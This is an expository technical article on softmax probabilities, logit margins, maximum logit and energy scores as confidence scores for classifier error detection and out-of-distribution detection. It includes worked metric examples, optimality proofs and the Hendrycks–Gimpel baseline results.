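# Softmax probabilities and logit margins as confidence scores for detecting errors and out-of-distribution inputs

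## The scores and how they are judged

A confidence score is a number that accompanies a classifier's prediction and should be high when the prediction is trustworthy and low when it is not. Neural network classifiers need such a score because they assign a class to every input. A network trained to classify cats, dogs and foxes will assign one of those three classes to a blurred image of a cat or an image of a teapot. The simplest confidence scores are computed from the same outputs the network uses to choose a class, so they require no retraining or second model. Researchers use them to detect both wrong predictions and inputs that do not resemble the training data.

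### From logits to scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a photograph's logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, the classifier predicts cat. The three powers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their sum is about 64.7, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

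The largest of these, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP (some papers call it the softmax response). The logit margin is the largest logit minus the second largest, so 4 − 2 = 2. The maximum logit is 4. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) defines all three, along with related scores such as the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Another related score, the energy score, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, here ln 64.7, or about 4.17. Its sign is chosen so that a higher score means a more familiar input.

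One can also divide all the logits by a positive number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. At T = 2 the example's logits become 2, 1 and 0.5 and the MSP drops to 0.63, while a temperature below 1 would raise it. The predicted class stays the same.

Networks usually learn their logits by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the softmax gives to the true class. The loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat, 2.17 if it shows a dog and 3.17 if it shows a fox.

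In work on training, "margin" has a second meaning. The training margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is 2 if the photograph shows a cat, −2 if it shows a dog and −3 if it shows a fox. It is negative whenever the prediction is wrong, and computing it requires the label. The logit margin does not depend on the label, so it is 2 in all three cases and can never be negative. It can therefore be computed for new inputs, but it may also be large when the prediction is wrong.

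### Two jobs for one score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed the related problems of error detection, which is identifying inputs the classifier gets wrong, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is identifying inputs from a different distribution than the training data. A good score for error detection is lower for wrong predictions than for right ones, and a good score for OOD detection is lower for OOD inputs than for in-distribution ones.

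An input can be unfamiliar in two ways, which Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training data is a covariate-shifted input, because it looks different from the training images but one of the two labels is still correct. A blurred photograph of a bear would be another. A meerkat or a house number is a new-class input, and any prediction on it is an error because neither label applies.

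*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines the same division formally. Covariate shift changes the distribution of images, P(x), but leaves the distribution of labels given an image, P(y|x), unchanged. Under new-class shift, which the paper calls "semantic shift", the test and training data share no labels. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) instead calls new-class inputs "label-shifted".

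The border between a new class and an unusual example of a known class isn't perfectly sharp. Yang and colleagues imagine a network trained with only the classes "dog" and "vehicle". A cat belongs to neither class, but the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is an unusual animal.

The table shows whether the score should be high or low for each kind of input. The last column is for the literal reading of OOD detection, where any departure from the training distribution counts as OOD.

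| Input | Prediction | Error detection | New-class detection | Detection of any shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | High | High | High |
| Familiar | Wrong | Low | High | High |
| Covariate-shifted | Right | High | High | Low |
| Covariate-shifted | Wrong | Low | High | Low |
| New class | Always wrong | Low | Low | Low |

When a classifier correctly labels a blurred image of a bear "bear" with a high score, the score is a success for error detection but a miss for detecting any distribution shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel included realistically distorted inputs among their OOD examples, whereas new-class detection, as Yang and colleagues define it, treats every image of a known class as in-distribution. Two published OOD figures may therefore measure different things.

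Familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong cause the opposite problem. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a standard OOD test counts a high score on them as correct because they are "inliers". Liang and colleagues note that even a perfect OOD detector would let all of these errors through. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that evaluations of how well a score catches a classifier's mistakes should use those mistakes as ground truth. They add that mistakes can be identified objectively, whereas calling a covariate-shifted input an "outlier" requires a subjective judgment, such as how much blur is too much.

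This seems right for safety monitoring, but new-class detection has other uses. Yang and colleagues mention data collection and continual learning, where the goal is to find categories the classifier lacks.

Much of the recent literature uses "failure detection" to mean error detection on a mixture of all these inputs. The goal in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) and *TrustLoRA* (2025), for example, is to accept correct predictions on familiar and covariate-shifted inputs and reject everything else.

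### Measuring a ranking

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If a classifier errs on 2% of inputs, a detector that approves every prediction is 98% accurate but catches no errors. Most standard metrics instead summarise how well the score ranks inputs across all thresholds.

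Five predictions are enough for a worked example. The table lists them from highest score to lowest, and each row gives the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it.

| Score | Prediction | Share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.95 | Right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.70 | Right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

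AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positive cases above the threshold against the share of negative cases above it as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If right predictions are the positive cases, the example has three positives and two negatives, which make six pairs. The right prediction scores higher in every pair except the one where it scores 0.70 and the wrong prediction scores 0.90. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 83%, compared with 50% for chance.

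AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision is the share of cases above the threshold that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive cases that lie above it. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each positive case. In the example, this gives the mean of 1, 1 and 3/4, or 0.92. If we instead treat the wrong predictions as the positive class and flip the sign of the scores, AUPR becomes the mean of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83, while AUROC stays at 5/6.

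A random score has an AUPR roughly equal to the base rate of the positive class, which is 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore insist on specifying which class is positive. An AUPR of 40% for errors is about what a random score would get here, but it would be well above chance for a classifier that errs on 2% of inputs.

Liang and colleagues explain that practitioners in OOD detection typically set the threshold so that familiar inputs pass at some target rate. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that also pass when that rate is 95%, so lower is better. For example, if the threshold admits 950 of 1,000 familiar inputs and 60 of 200 OOD inputs, FPR95 is 30%.

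### Abstaining, and what it costs

Selective classification lets the classifier abstain when its score falls below the threshold, and it may pass the case to a person. The basic quantities are coverage (the share of inputs accepted) and selective risk (the error rate among accepted inputs), shown in the last two columns of the five-prediction table. Risk is 0 at 40% coverage, 1/3 at 60%, 1/4 at 80% and 2/5 at full coverage. Raising the threshold does not always lower risk. Going from 80% to 60% coverage increases it because the prediction dropped is correct.

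AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over all thresholds, and lower is better. For the five predictions it is (0 + 0 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 2/5) / 5, about 0.197. An ideal score would rank all three correct predictions first, for an AURC of 0.13. A random score would have an average AURC of 0.4, the classifier's overall error rate.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or AURC is the better summary. AUROC measures only the ranking, not how often the classifier is right. Some confidence methods alter the classifier itself, and Jaeger and colleagues argue that such a method could raise its AUROC by causing extra, easily spotted errors, which would make the system worse. They recommend AURC, which combines accuracy and ranking.

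Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, object that AURC depends so heavily on accuracy that it can hide differences in ranking between classifiers. Cattelan and Silva point out that an AURC of 0.05 might be the best possible for one classifier and no better than random for another. They propose a normalised AURC, which is 0 for the ideal ranking and 1 for a random one. For the five predictions, it is (0.197 − 0.13) / (0.4 − 0.13), or about 0.25. The dispute matters much less when comparing scores on one fixed classifier, since accuracy is then the same for all of them.

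A user who needs a specific accuracy may not want an average. Galil and colleagues also use the largest coverage at which a classifier meets a required accuracy. In the example, that coverage is 40% for an accuracy of 100% and 80% for an accuracy of 75%.

The reject option is older than modern neural networks. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading worn or noisy printed characters as a statistical decision problem. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and sought the system with the lowest expected risk or the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Liang and colleagues describe the formulation in his 1970 paper, which assigns a loss of 1 to an error and ε to a rejection. If the class probabilities are exact, the best policy is to accept a prediction when its probability exceeds 1 − ε. For example,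 a rejection loss of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.9.

Neural networks began using the margin with a digit reader for US postal codes. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) reported a 1% error rate on handwritten digits after rejecting about 9% of them. The system accepted a digit only if the largest output was above one threshold, the second largest was below another, and the gap between the two was above a third. The network was trained towards a target of +1 for the correct digit and −1 for the rest, so its outputs were not softmax logits, but the gap is recognisably the logit margin. LeCun and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test set, so the rejection rate needed for 1% error would probably be somewhat higher on new data. They also showed some strangely drawn digits, quite unlike the training data, that the network classified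 correctly. These are early examples of covariate-shifted inputs that a good error detector should accept.

Liang and colleagues also connect the margin to support vector machines, an older family of classifiers for which the gap between the top two outputs had served as a confidence score.

### Calibration is a different property

Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among predictions made at 80%, for example, 80% should be right. The ranking metrics do not measure calibration. A classifier is overconfident where its stated probabilities are higher than its accuracy, and underconfident where they are lower. The five predictions above have an average score of 0.82, but only 60% of them are right, so they are overconfident on the whole.

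The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Galil and colleagues use 15 bins. They also note that only scores between 0 and 1 can be calibrated, whereas any numerical score can be used for ranking. Logit margins can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, but they may still rank predictions well.

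Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. Galil and colleagues show this with two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is only 50% because its right and wrong predictions have the same score, and no threshold can bring its error rate below 5%. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and gives its right predictions 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. Each score is 0.4 away from the actual accuracy of the predictions that receive it (100% and 0%), so its ECE is 0.4. Its AUROC is 100% because every right prediction scores higher than every wrong one. An investor who acts only on model B's 0.6 predictions never makes a bad trade, at a coverage of 40%.

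Scores can also be far too high and still rank predictions well. If a classifier gave 0.999 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, the wrong answers' scores would be much too high, but a threshold of 0.99 would still separate them from the right ones. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC and AURC unchanged. Squaring the scores of the five predictions lowers their average from 0.82 to 0.70, much closer to the actual accuracy of 60%, but AUROC remains 5/6.

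Whether a confidence score needs to rank predictions well or give accurate probabilities depends on how it is used. Galil and colleagues contrast an investor, who can decline to trade, with a weather forecaster, who has to issue a probability every time. Even a perfect ranking of forecasts is of little help to the forecaster if the stated probabilities are wrong.

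## How maximum softmax probability, logit margin and maximum logit rank inputs

MSP, the logit margin and the maximum logit are all computed from the same logits, but they can rank inputs differently because they differ in which logits they use and how much weight they give each one.

### MSP as a softened margin

Write z₁ for the largest logit, z₂ for the second largest, and so on down to z_K, where K is the number of classes. MSP is e^z₁ divided by the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Dividing both parts of the fraction by e^z₁ gives

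MSP = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂) + e^−(z₁ − z₃) + … + e^−(z₁ − z_K)).

MSP therefore depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. For the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 1, the gaps are 2 and 3, so MSP is 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.050), or 0.844. A class with a logit 10 below the top one would add only 0.00005 to the denominator.

A second form makes the comparison with the margin easier. The odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p), and taking the logarithm of MSP's odds gives

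ln(MSP / (1 − MSP)) = z₁ − ln(e^z₂ + … + e^z_K).

These log-odds rise whenever MSP rises, so they rank inputs in the same order as MSP. The subtracted term is a smooth version of the largest rival logit, z₂. It is never below z₂ and exceeds it by more when several rival logits are close to the top logit. The logit margin subtracts z₂ itself. In the example, MSP's log-odds are 4 − 2.31 = 1.69, while the margin is 4 − 2 = 2.

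With two classes, z₂ is the only logit other than the largest, so the smooth maximum equals z₂ and the log-odds equal the margin m. MSP is then 1 / (1 + e^−m), which increases with m, so MSP and the margin rank inputs identically, as Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) point out in *The Margin Knows the Background*.

With more classes, the margin only limits the range in which MSP can lie. The runner-up adds exactly e^−m to the denominator and every other rival adds at most that much, so

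1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^−m) ≤ MSP ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−m).

MSP reaches the lower limit when all the other classes tie for second place, and approaches the upper limit when all but the top two classes have much lower logits. For a margin of 2, the range is 0.79 to 0.88 with three classes, but 0.007 to 0.88 with 1,000. With 1,000 classes, a margin of 2 therefore barely constrains MSP, while a margin of 12 means MSP must be at least 0.994. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, apply the same two expressions to average margins to bound how far a network's confidence can separate familiar inputs from outliers.

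The bounds also limit how much the MSP and margin rankings can disagree. MSP's log-odds always lie between m − ln(K − 1) and m, where m is the margin and K is the number of classes. On a 1,000-class task, ln(K − 1) is about 6.9, so an input whose margin is more than 6.9 above another's must also have the higher MSP. With ten classes, a lead of 2.2 is enough.

### Two inputs ranked in opposite orders

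*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) gives an example in which maximum softmax probability (MSP) and logit margin rank two images in opposite orders. The first image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the second has 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. MSP ranks the first image higher. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e to the power of their logit gap, so the logit margins are ln(0.60 / 0.39) = 0.43 and ln(0.55 / 0.23) = 0.87, which rank the second image higher.

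In the first image, the leading class has one strong rival. In the second, it is much more probable than either rival, but the two rivals have a combined probability of 0.45. The margin compares the leading class only with its stronger rival, whereas MSP depends on the rivals' combined probability. If the probabilities are accurate, predictions like the first will be right 60% of the time and predictions like the second 55%, so MSP ranks them better. The margin can rank them better only if the probabilities are misleading, for example because the network gives too much probability to classes that are effectively ruled out.

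Kuboyama compares the images by the difference between the top two probabilities, which is 0.21 for the first image and 0.32 for the second. This agrees with the logit margin here, but the two scores can rank predictions differently. For example, one prediction might have a probability of 0.50 with fifty other classes at 0.01 each, while another has 0.90 with two other classes at 0.05 each. The first prediction has the larger logit margin (3.9 against 2.9), but the second has the larger probability difference (0.85 against 0.49). If these probabilities are accurate, ranking by logit margin puts a prediction that is wrong half the time above one that is wrong a tenth of the time.

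### The overall level of the logits

The table starts with the running example and changes its logits in different ways.

| Logits | MSP | Logit margin | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 2 | 4 | 4.17 |
| 4, 2, −6 | 0.88 | 2 | 4 | 4.13 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 2 | 4 | 4.24 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 4 | 4.72 |
| 14, 12, 11 | 0.84 | 2 | 14 | 14.17 |

The margin does not depend on the third logit, and the maximum logit does not depend on any of the other logits. The last row adds 10 to every logit, which leaves the gaps between them unchanged. MSP and the margin therefore stay the same, but the maximum logit and the energy score both rise by 10.

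Which order is right depends on whether the overall level of the logits carries information. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for logits of 4, 2, 1 as for 14, 12, 11. It therefore does not directly train the network to give familiar inputs a higher level than unfamiliar ones. If the level does track familiarity, that is a by-product of how the network learned.

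Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, study systems that rank candidates, such as possible diseases for a patient. They split each candidate's score into a level shared by all the candidates for that case and a part specific to the candidate. The top score includes the shared level, but the margin cancels it, as does any weighted sum of the scores whose weights add up to zero, such as the top score minus the average of the others.

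The margin cancels the overall level of the scores. This helps if the level is noise, but the level can also be evidence about whether the list contains a right answer. For example, a search engine that holds no relevant document might give every document a low score. Jiang and colleagues therefore expected the margin to be better for judging whether the top candidate is correct and worse for judging whether any candidate is, and they found this in their document-retrieval tests. For a classifier, these judgments roughly correspond to error detection and new-class detection.

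The relation between the maximum logit and MSP is exact. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

ln MSP = z₁ − ln(e^z₁ + … + e^z_K).

The term after the minus sign is the energy score, so the maximum logit equals the energy score plus ln MSP. In the running example, 4 = 4.17 − 0.17. The maximum logit therefore combines the network's overall activation with the relative certainty of its prediction, and a high value of one can offset a low value of the other.

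Sahoo and colleagues split the maximum logit differently, into the average of the top two logits, which they call "typicality", plus half the margin, which they call "separability". An input with top logits of 10 and 9.8 scores 9.9 + 0.1 = 10, while one with 4 and −4 scores 0 + 4 = 4. The maximum logit therefore ranks the first input far higher, even though its margin is only 0.2 and the second input's is 8.

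Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, define energy, a term borrowed from physics, as −T ln(e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)), which is lower for more familiar inputs. The energy score used here sets T to 1 and reverses the sign. It lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus ln K, so it behaves like a smooth version of the maximum logit.

The energy score is also awkward for detecting errors because, at a fixed top logit, it always rises when the other logits rise. Raising the second logit from 2 to 4 in the table turns a fairly clear prediction into a tie and cuts MSP from 0.84 to 0.49, yet the energy score rises from 4.17 to 4.72. The energy score can detect errors only to the extent that misclassified inputs have lower logits overall.

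The energy score would have a more natural interpretation for OOD detection if e^z_k were proportional to how often input x occurs together with class k. The sum over classes would then be proportional to how often x occurs at all, so the energy score would rank inputs from common to rare. The maximum logit would rank them by how often they occur together with their predicted class. However, a network can have perfect softmax probabilities without meeting this condition, because adding the same amount to all the logits of a single input doesn't change its probabilities.

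Jiang and colleagues prove that the distributions of the top score and the margin on unlabelled inputs cannot, in general, show which is the better confidence score. In their construction the two scores are independent, and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one case a prediction is right exactly when its margin exceeds 0.5, and in another it is right exactly when its top score exceeds 0.5. Both cases have the same score distributions and an overall accuracy of 50%. Accepting the half of inputs with the largest margins gives 100% accuracy in the first case and 50% in the second, while accepting by top score gives the reverse. Telling the cases apart requires labels or other information beyond the scores.

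### Ties caused by rounding

MSP can also lose information to rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything below about 2^−24, or 0.00000006, to 1 gives exactly 1. The runner-up's term in the MSP formula, e^−m, falls below that size once the margin m exceeds 24 × ln 2, or about 16.6. Margins above about 17 therefore all produce a computed MSP of exactly 1, unless many other classes have logits close to the runner-up's. For example, two inputs with margins of 18 and 30 get the same MSP, although their margins still distinguish them.

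Such ties matter most to users who want very few errors. If 30% of a classifier's predictions tie at 1, even the strictest usable threshold accepts all 30%, including any errors among them. The margin at which ties begin depends on the numerical precision. It is about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic, which Kuboyama used to compute the softmax after running the networks in 32-bit. In the two common 16-bit formats, it is about 7.6 and 5.5.

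The two inputs have different exact MSPs, but the calculation rounds both to 1. Taking the logarithm of the rounded values doesn't separate them because it gives 0 for both. The log-odds formula never adds the small terms to 1, so it largely preserves the true MSP order even at large margins.

### When MSP is the best possible score

Chow's rule minimises the average loss by accepting a prediction when its probability exceeds 1 − ε, where ε is the loss for rejecting an input. To prove this, let P(k|x) be the true probability that input x belongs to class k. Predicting class k has an expected loss of 1 − P(k|x), which is smallest for the most probable class. Accepting that prediction is better than rejecting it when this loss is below ε, so its probability must exceed 1 − ε. The decision on one input does not affect the others, so making the best choice for each input also minimises the average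 loss. If the softmax probabilities equal the true ones, the best policy is therefore to accept a prediction when its MSP exceeds 1 − ε.

If the probabilities are exact, accepting the inputs with the highest MSP also gives the lowest expected selective risk at any coverage, for a user who fixes the coverage instead of the rejection loss. The expected number of errors among the accepted inputs is the sum of their values of 1 − MSP, which is smallest when those inputs have the highest MSP.

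The margin can lose information needed to decide which inputs to reject, as Kuboyama's two images show. Their expected losses are 0.40 and 0.45, so with a rejection loss of 0.42, the best policy is to accept the first and reject the second. No threshold on the margin can do this, because any threshold low enough to accept the first image also accepts the second.

Heng and Soh reach a related result through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about choosing between two hypotheses, in this case that the classifier is right or that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. The lemma implies that, among all rules that reject the same share of right predictions, accepting inputs whose ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x) exceeds a threshold lets through the smallest share of wrong ones. Any score that always rises with this ratio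 works equally well.

To connect the ratio to MSP, write q(x) for the probability that the prediction on x is right and π for the classifier's overall accuracy. Bayes' rule gives

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = (p_c(x) / p_w(x)) × (π / (1 − π)).

For example, if overall accuracy is 80%, the last factor is 4. An input whose prediction has a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9, so its density among right predictions is 9/4 = 2.25 times its density among wrong ones. Since π is the same for every input, q(x) and the ratio rank inputs identically. Heng and Soh assume that MSP equals q(x) at every input, which makes MSP optimal.

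This assumption is weaker than the one in Chow's proof because it concerns only the predicted class, so the other probabilities may be wrong. Ranking inputs requires an even weaker assumption, that q(x) rises whenever MSP does, which an overconfident network can still satisfy.

For the margin, Heng and Soh need a second assumption. Let L be the total softmax probability outside the top two classes and d₂ the probability of the runner-up. Then

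logit margin = ln(MSP / (1 − MSP)) + ln(1 + L / d₂).

With two classes, L is 0, so the margin is optimal whenever MSP is. With more classes, the last term varies between inputs and can change their order. Heng and Soh assume that L is much smaller than d₂, which keeps this term small. They state in their theorem that the margin is optimal under this assumption, but they prove only that it is approximately optimal.

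### How far real networks meet the assumptions

Heng and Soh acknowledge that modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and say that their assumptions are meant to clarify the theory and need not hold in practice. Even a low ECE would not be enough to satisfy the theorem, because ECE compares only averages and the theorem needs the right probability at each input. The imaginary stock predictor, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 50%, does not meet that requirement.

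The assumption fails for inputs from new classes. If an input is certain to belong to a new class, the classifier has no chance of being right, but MSP is still at least 1/K. MSP could still rank such inputs correctly if it were lower for all of them than for any input from a known class, but the softmax doesn't ensure this. MSP can therefore be optimal for detecting errors on familiar inputs and still fail to detect unfamiliar ones.

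The support for the margin's extra assumption is weak. Heng and Soh point to high top-5 accuracy, meaning that the true class is usually among the network's five highest-scoring classes. That does not show that the top two classes hold nearly all the probability, because the third, fourth and fifth could together hold as much as the second. In Kuboyama's pair, L / d₂ is 0.03 for the first image and 0.96 for the second. The assumption therefore holds well for the first image but fails for the second, which is why the margin reverses their order.

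If maximum softmax probability (MSP) equaled the true chance that the prediction was right for each input, no other score could beat it except by luck. Heng and Soh found that the logit margin usually did better than MSP on images, which implies that MSP misranked enough inputs for a cruder score to improve on it.

### The geometric margin

Liang and colleagues propose the geometric margin, a variant of the logit margin that corrects for differences in scale between classes. The last layer of a typical network computes each logit as z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h is the vector of features extracted from the input, w_k is a vector of weights for class k and b_k is a constant. The points where z_k is 0 form a flat surface, and dividing z_k by the length of w_k gives the signed distance from h to that surface. The geometric margin is the largest of these distances minus the second largest. The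 idea comes from support vector machines, where distance from the boundary between two classes is used as a measure of confidence.

If all the weight vectors have the same length, the geometric margin ranks inputs as the logit margin does. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and the largest distance may not belong to the predicted class. For example, if two classes have logits of 4 and 2 and weight vectors of length 2 and 0.5, their distances are 2 and 4. The network predicts the first class, but the geometric margin measures how much the second class's distance exceeds the first's. Despite its name, the geometric margin is not the distance to the boundary between the top two classes, which is the logit margin divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

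Liang and colleagues illustrate the scores with four classes of points in a plane, centred on the corners of a square. All four weight vectors have length 1, so the two margins are equal. Rejecting 20% of the points by margin removed those near the boundaries between classes, while rejecting 20% by MSP removed those near the centre, where all four classes meet.

For example, the point (1.2, 0.05) is far from the centre but almost on a boundary, while (0.3, 0.3) is closer to the centre but further from any boundary. The classifier gives the first point an MSP of 0.44 and a margin of 0.07, and the second an MSP of 0.37 and a margin of 0.42. The true probability that the prediction is right, calculated from the known class distributions, is 0.62 for the first point and 0.89 for the second, so the margin ranks them correctly and MSP does not.

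This is consistent with Chow's rule, because the classifier's logits are nearly seven times too small for the softmax to equal the true probabilities. An MSP computed from the true probabilities would rank the second point higher. The margin's advantage also depends on errors being concentrated near the boundaries. When Liang and colleagues added enough noise to mix the classes thoroughly, the margin was no longer the better score at high coverage.

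## The first baseline experiments on errors and out-of-distribution inputs

The proofs that MSP is the best possible score rest on assumptions that real networks may not meet, so researchers have to measure how well it ranks inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel posted their first measurements in October 2016 and published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They proposed MSP as a baseline, meaning a simple method that more elaborate ones should beat. Their networks are small by current standards, so their numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

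### The procedure

For each task, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained an ordinary classifier, with nothing added to help detection. They recorded the MSP of each prediction on test examples and computed AUROC and AUPR for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. For OOD detection, they compared the MSPs on the test set with those on inputs from another source.

The image tasks used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes). The MNIST classifier had three fully connected layers of 256 units, and the CIFAR classifiers were 40-layer residual networks. For text, a linear classifier on averaged word vectors classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and similar small models sorted newsgroup posts and Reuters news stories by subject. For part-of-speech tagging, a recurrent network labelled the words of *Wall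 Street Journal* articles and a two-layer network labelled tweets. Another recurrent network transcribed the sounds in TIMIT, a corpus of recorded English speech.

For speech recognition, Hendrycks and Gimpel left out the logit of the "blank" symbol when computing the softmax for detection, because the recogniser outputs this symbol at most time steps, with high confidence whatever the input.

### Detecting errors

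The table gives the published error-detection results in percent. The figure in brackets is the AUPR of a random score.

| Task | Test error | AUROC | AUPR for errors | Mean MSP on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7 | 97 | 48 (1.7) | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0 | 93 | 43 (5) | 80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 87 | 62 (21) | 66 |
| IMDB reviews | 11.9 | 82 | 36 (12) | 74 |
| 15 newsgroups | 7.3 | 89 | 42 (7.3) | 53 |
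| Reuters, 6 subjects | 2.5 | 89 | 35 (2.5) | 77 |
| Reuters, 40 subjects | 7.6 | 91 | 45 (7.6) | 62 |
| *Wall Street Journal* tags | 3.7 | 96 | 51 (3.7) | 71 |
| Twitter tags | 12.6 | 89 | 53 (13) | 69 |

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked correct answers above wrong ones far more often than chance on every task. The MNIST network had the highest mean MSP on its errors, at 86%, and also the best AUROC, which is possible because its correct answers scored even higher. IMDB has only two classes, so the logit margin would have given the same AUROC of 82%.

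The AUPR for errors looks low beside the AUROC, mainly because errors were rare. The network misclassified 169 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set. A threshold that flagged 80% of the errors and only 1.5% of the correct predictions would catch 135 errors but raise 147 false alarms, for a precision of 48%. CIFAR-100 had a lower AUROC than MNIST but a higher AUPR, since a fifth of its predictions were wrong. The AUPR of MSP was about 28 times that of a random score on MNIST and 3 times on CIFAR-100.

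Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the mean MSP on wrong answers to show that softmax probabilities are misleading when read alone. This is limited evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated classifier that makes 100 predictions at 0.9 and gets 90 right also has a mean MSP of 0.9 on its ten errors. Comparing mean MSP with accuracy over all predictions is a better check. In *MNIST Softmax Stats*, a notebook from the code for the paper's first version, one MNIST network had a mean MSP of 99.5% and an accuracy of 98.5%, so it made about three times as many errors as its probabilities implied.

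### Detecting out-of-distribution inputs

The OOD inputs ranged from pure noise to text on subjects left out of training. The table shows some of the results, again in percent.

| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
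| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed characters) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| IMDB reviews | Product reviews | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 75 | 65 |
| Reuters, 40 subjects | 12 other subjects | 95 | 47 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80 | 81 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |
| TIMIT speech | Chinese speech | 85 | 64 |

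The newsgroup result is a real failure because posts from the five unseen newsgroups belong to new classes, yet their mean MSP was 65%, higher than the 53% for misclassified posts from the 15 newsgroups used in training.

The 61% for weblogs is harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the blogs were unusually close in style to the newspaper text. A blog's words are still nouns, verbs and so on, so the tagger may have labelled most of them correctly, and high scores would then have been appropriate for error detection. The 95% for product reviews is also hard to interpret. Product reviews can be positive or negative too, and Hendrycks and Gimpel did not report how often the film-review classifier judged them correctly. If it usually did, a monitor would have rejected many correct predictions because of the same low scores that produced the high AUROC.

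The paper also describes the in-distribution examples in two ways, once as the correctly classified test examples and once as all test examples. Misclassified examples tend to have low MSPs, so leaving them out makes OOD detection look easier. *MNIST Softmax Stats* computes AUROC both ways. For Gaussian noise, it is 89.1% against correctly classified digits and 88.3% against all digits. The first version of the paper reports 89%.

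The gap is small for MNIST because the network made few errors. It could be much larger for CIFAR-100, where the test error was 20.7%. Suppose the published AUROC of 91% against SUN covers only correctly classified images, and the misclassified ones rank no better than chance against SUN images. AUROC for the whole test set would then be 0.793 × 0.91 + 0.207 × 0.5, or about 83%.

### Why noise at 91% confidence was still detectable

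The MNIST network gave images of random noise a mean MSP of 91%, but MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90% because the digits scored even higher. In *MNIST Softmax Stats*, the mean MSP was 0.998 on correctly classified digits and 0.917 on noise. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore let much of the noise through, while one very close to 1 would do much better.

Even a good threshold could not have separated noise from difficult digits, because the digits that the network misclassified had a mean MSP of 0.848, lower than the mean for noise. A low score was a reason to distrust the prediction, but not a way to tell whether the input was a badly written digit or something else.

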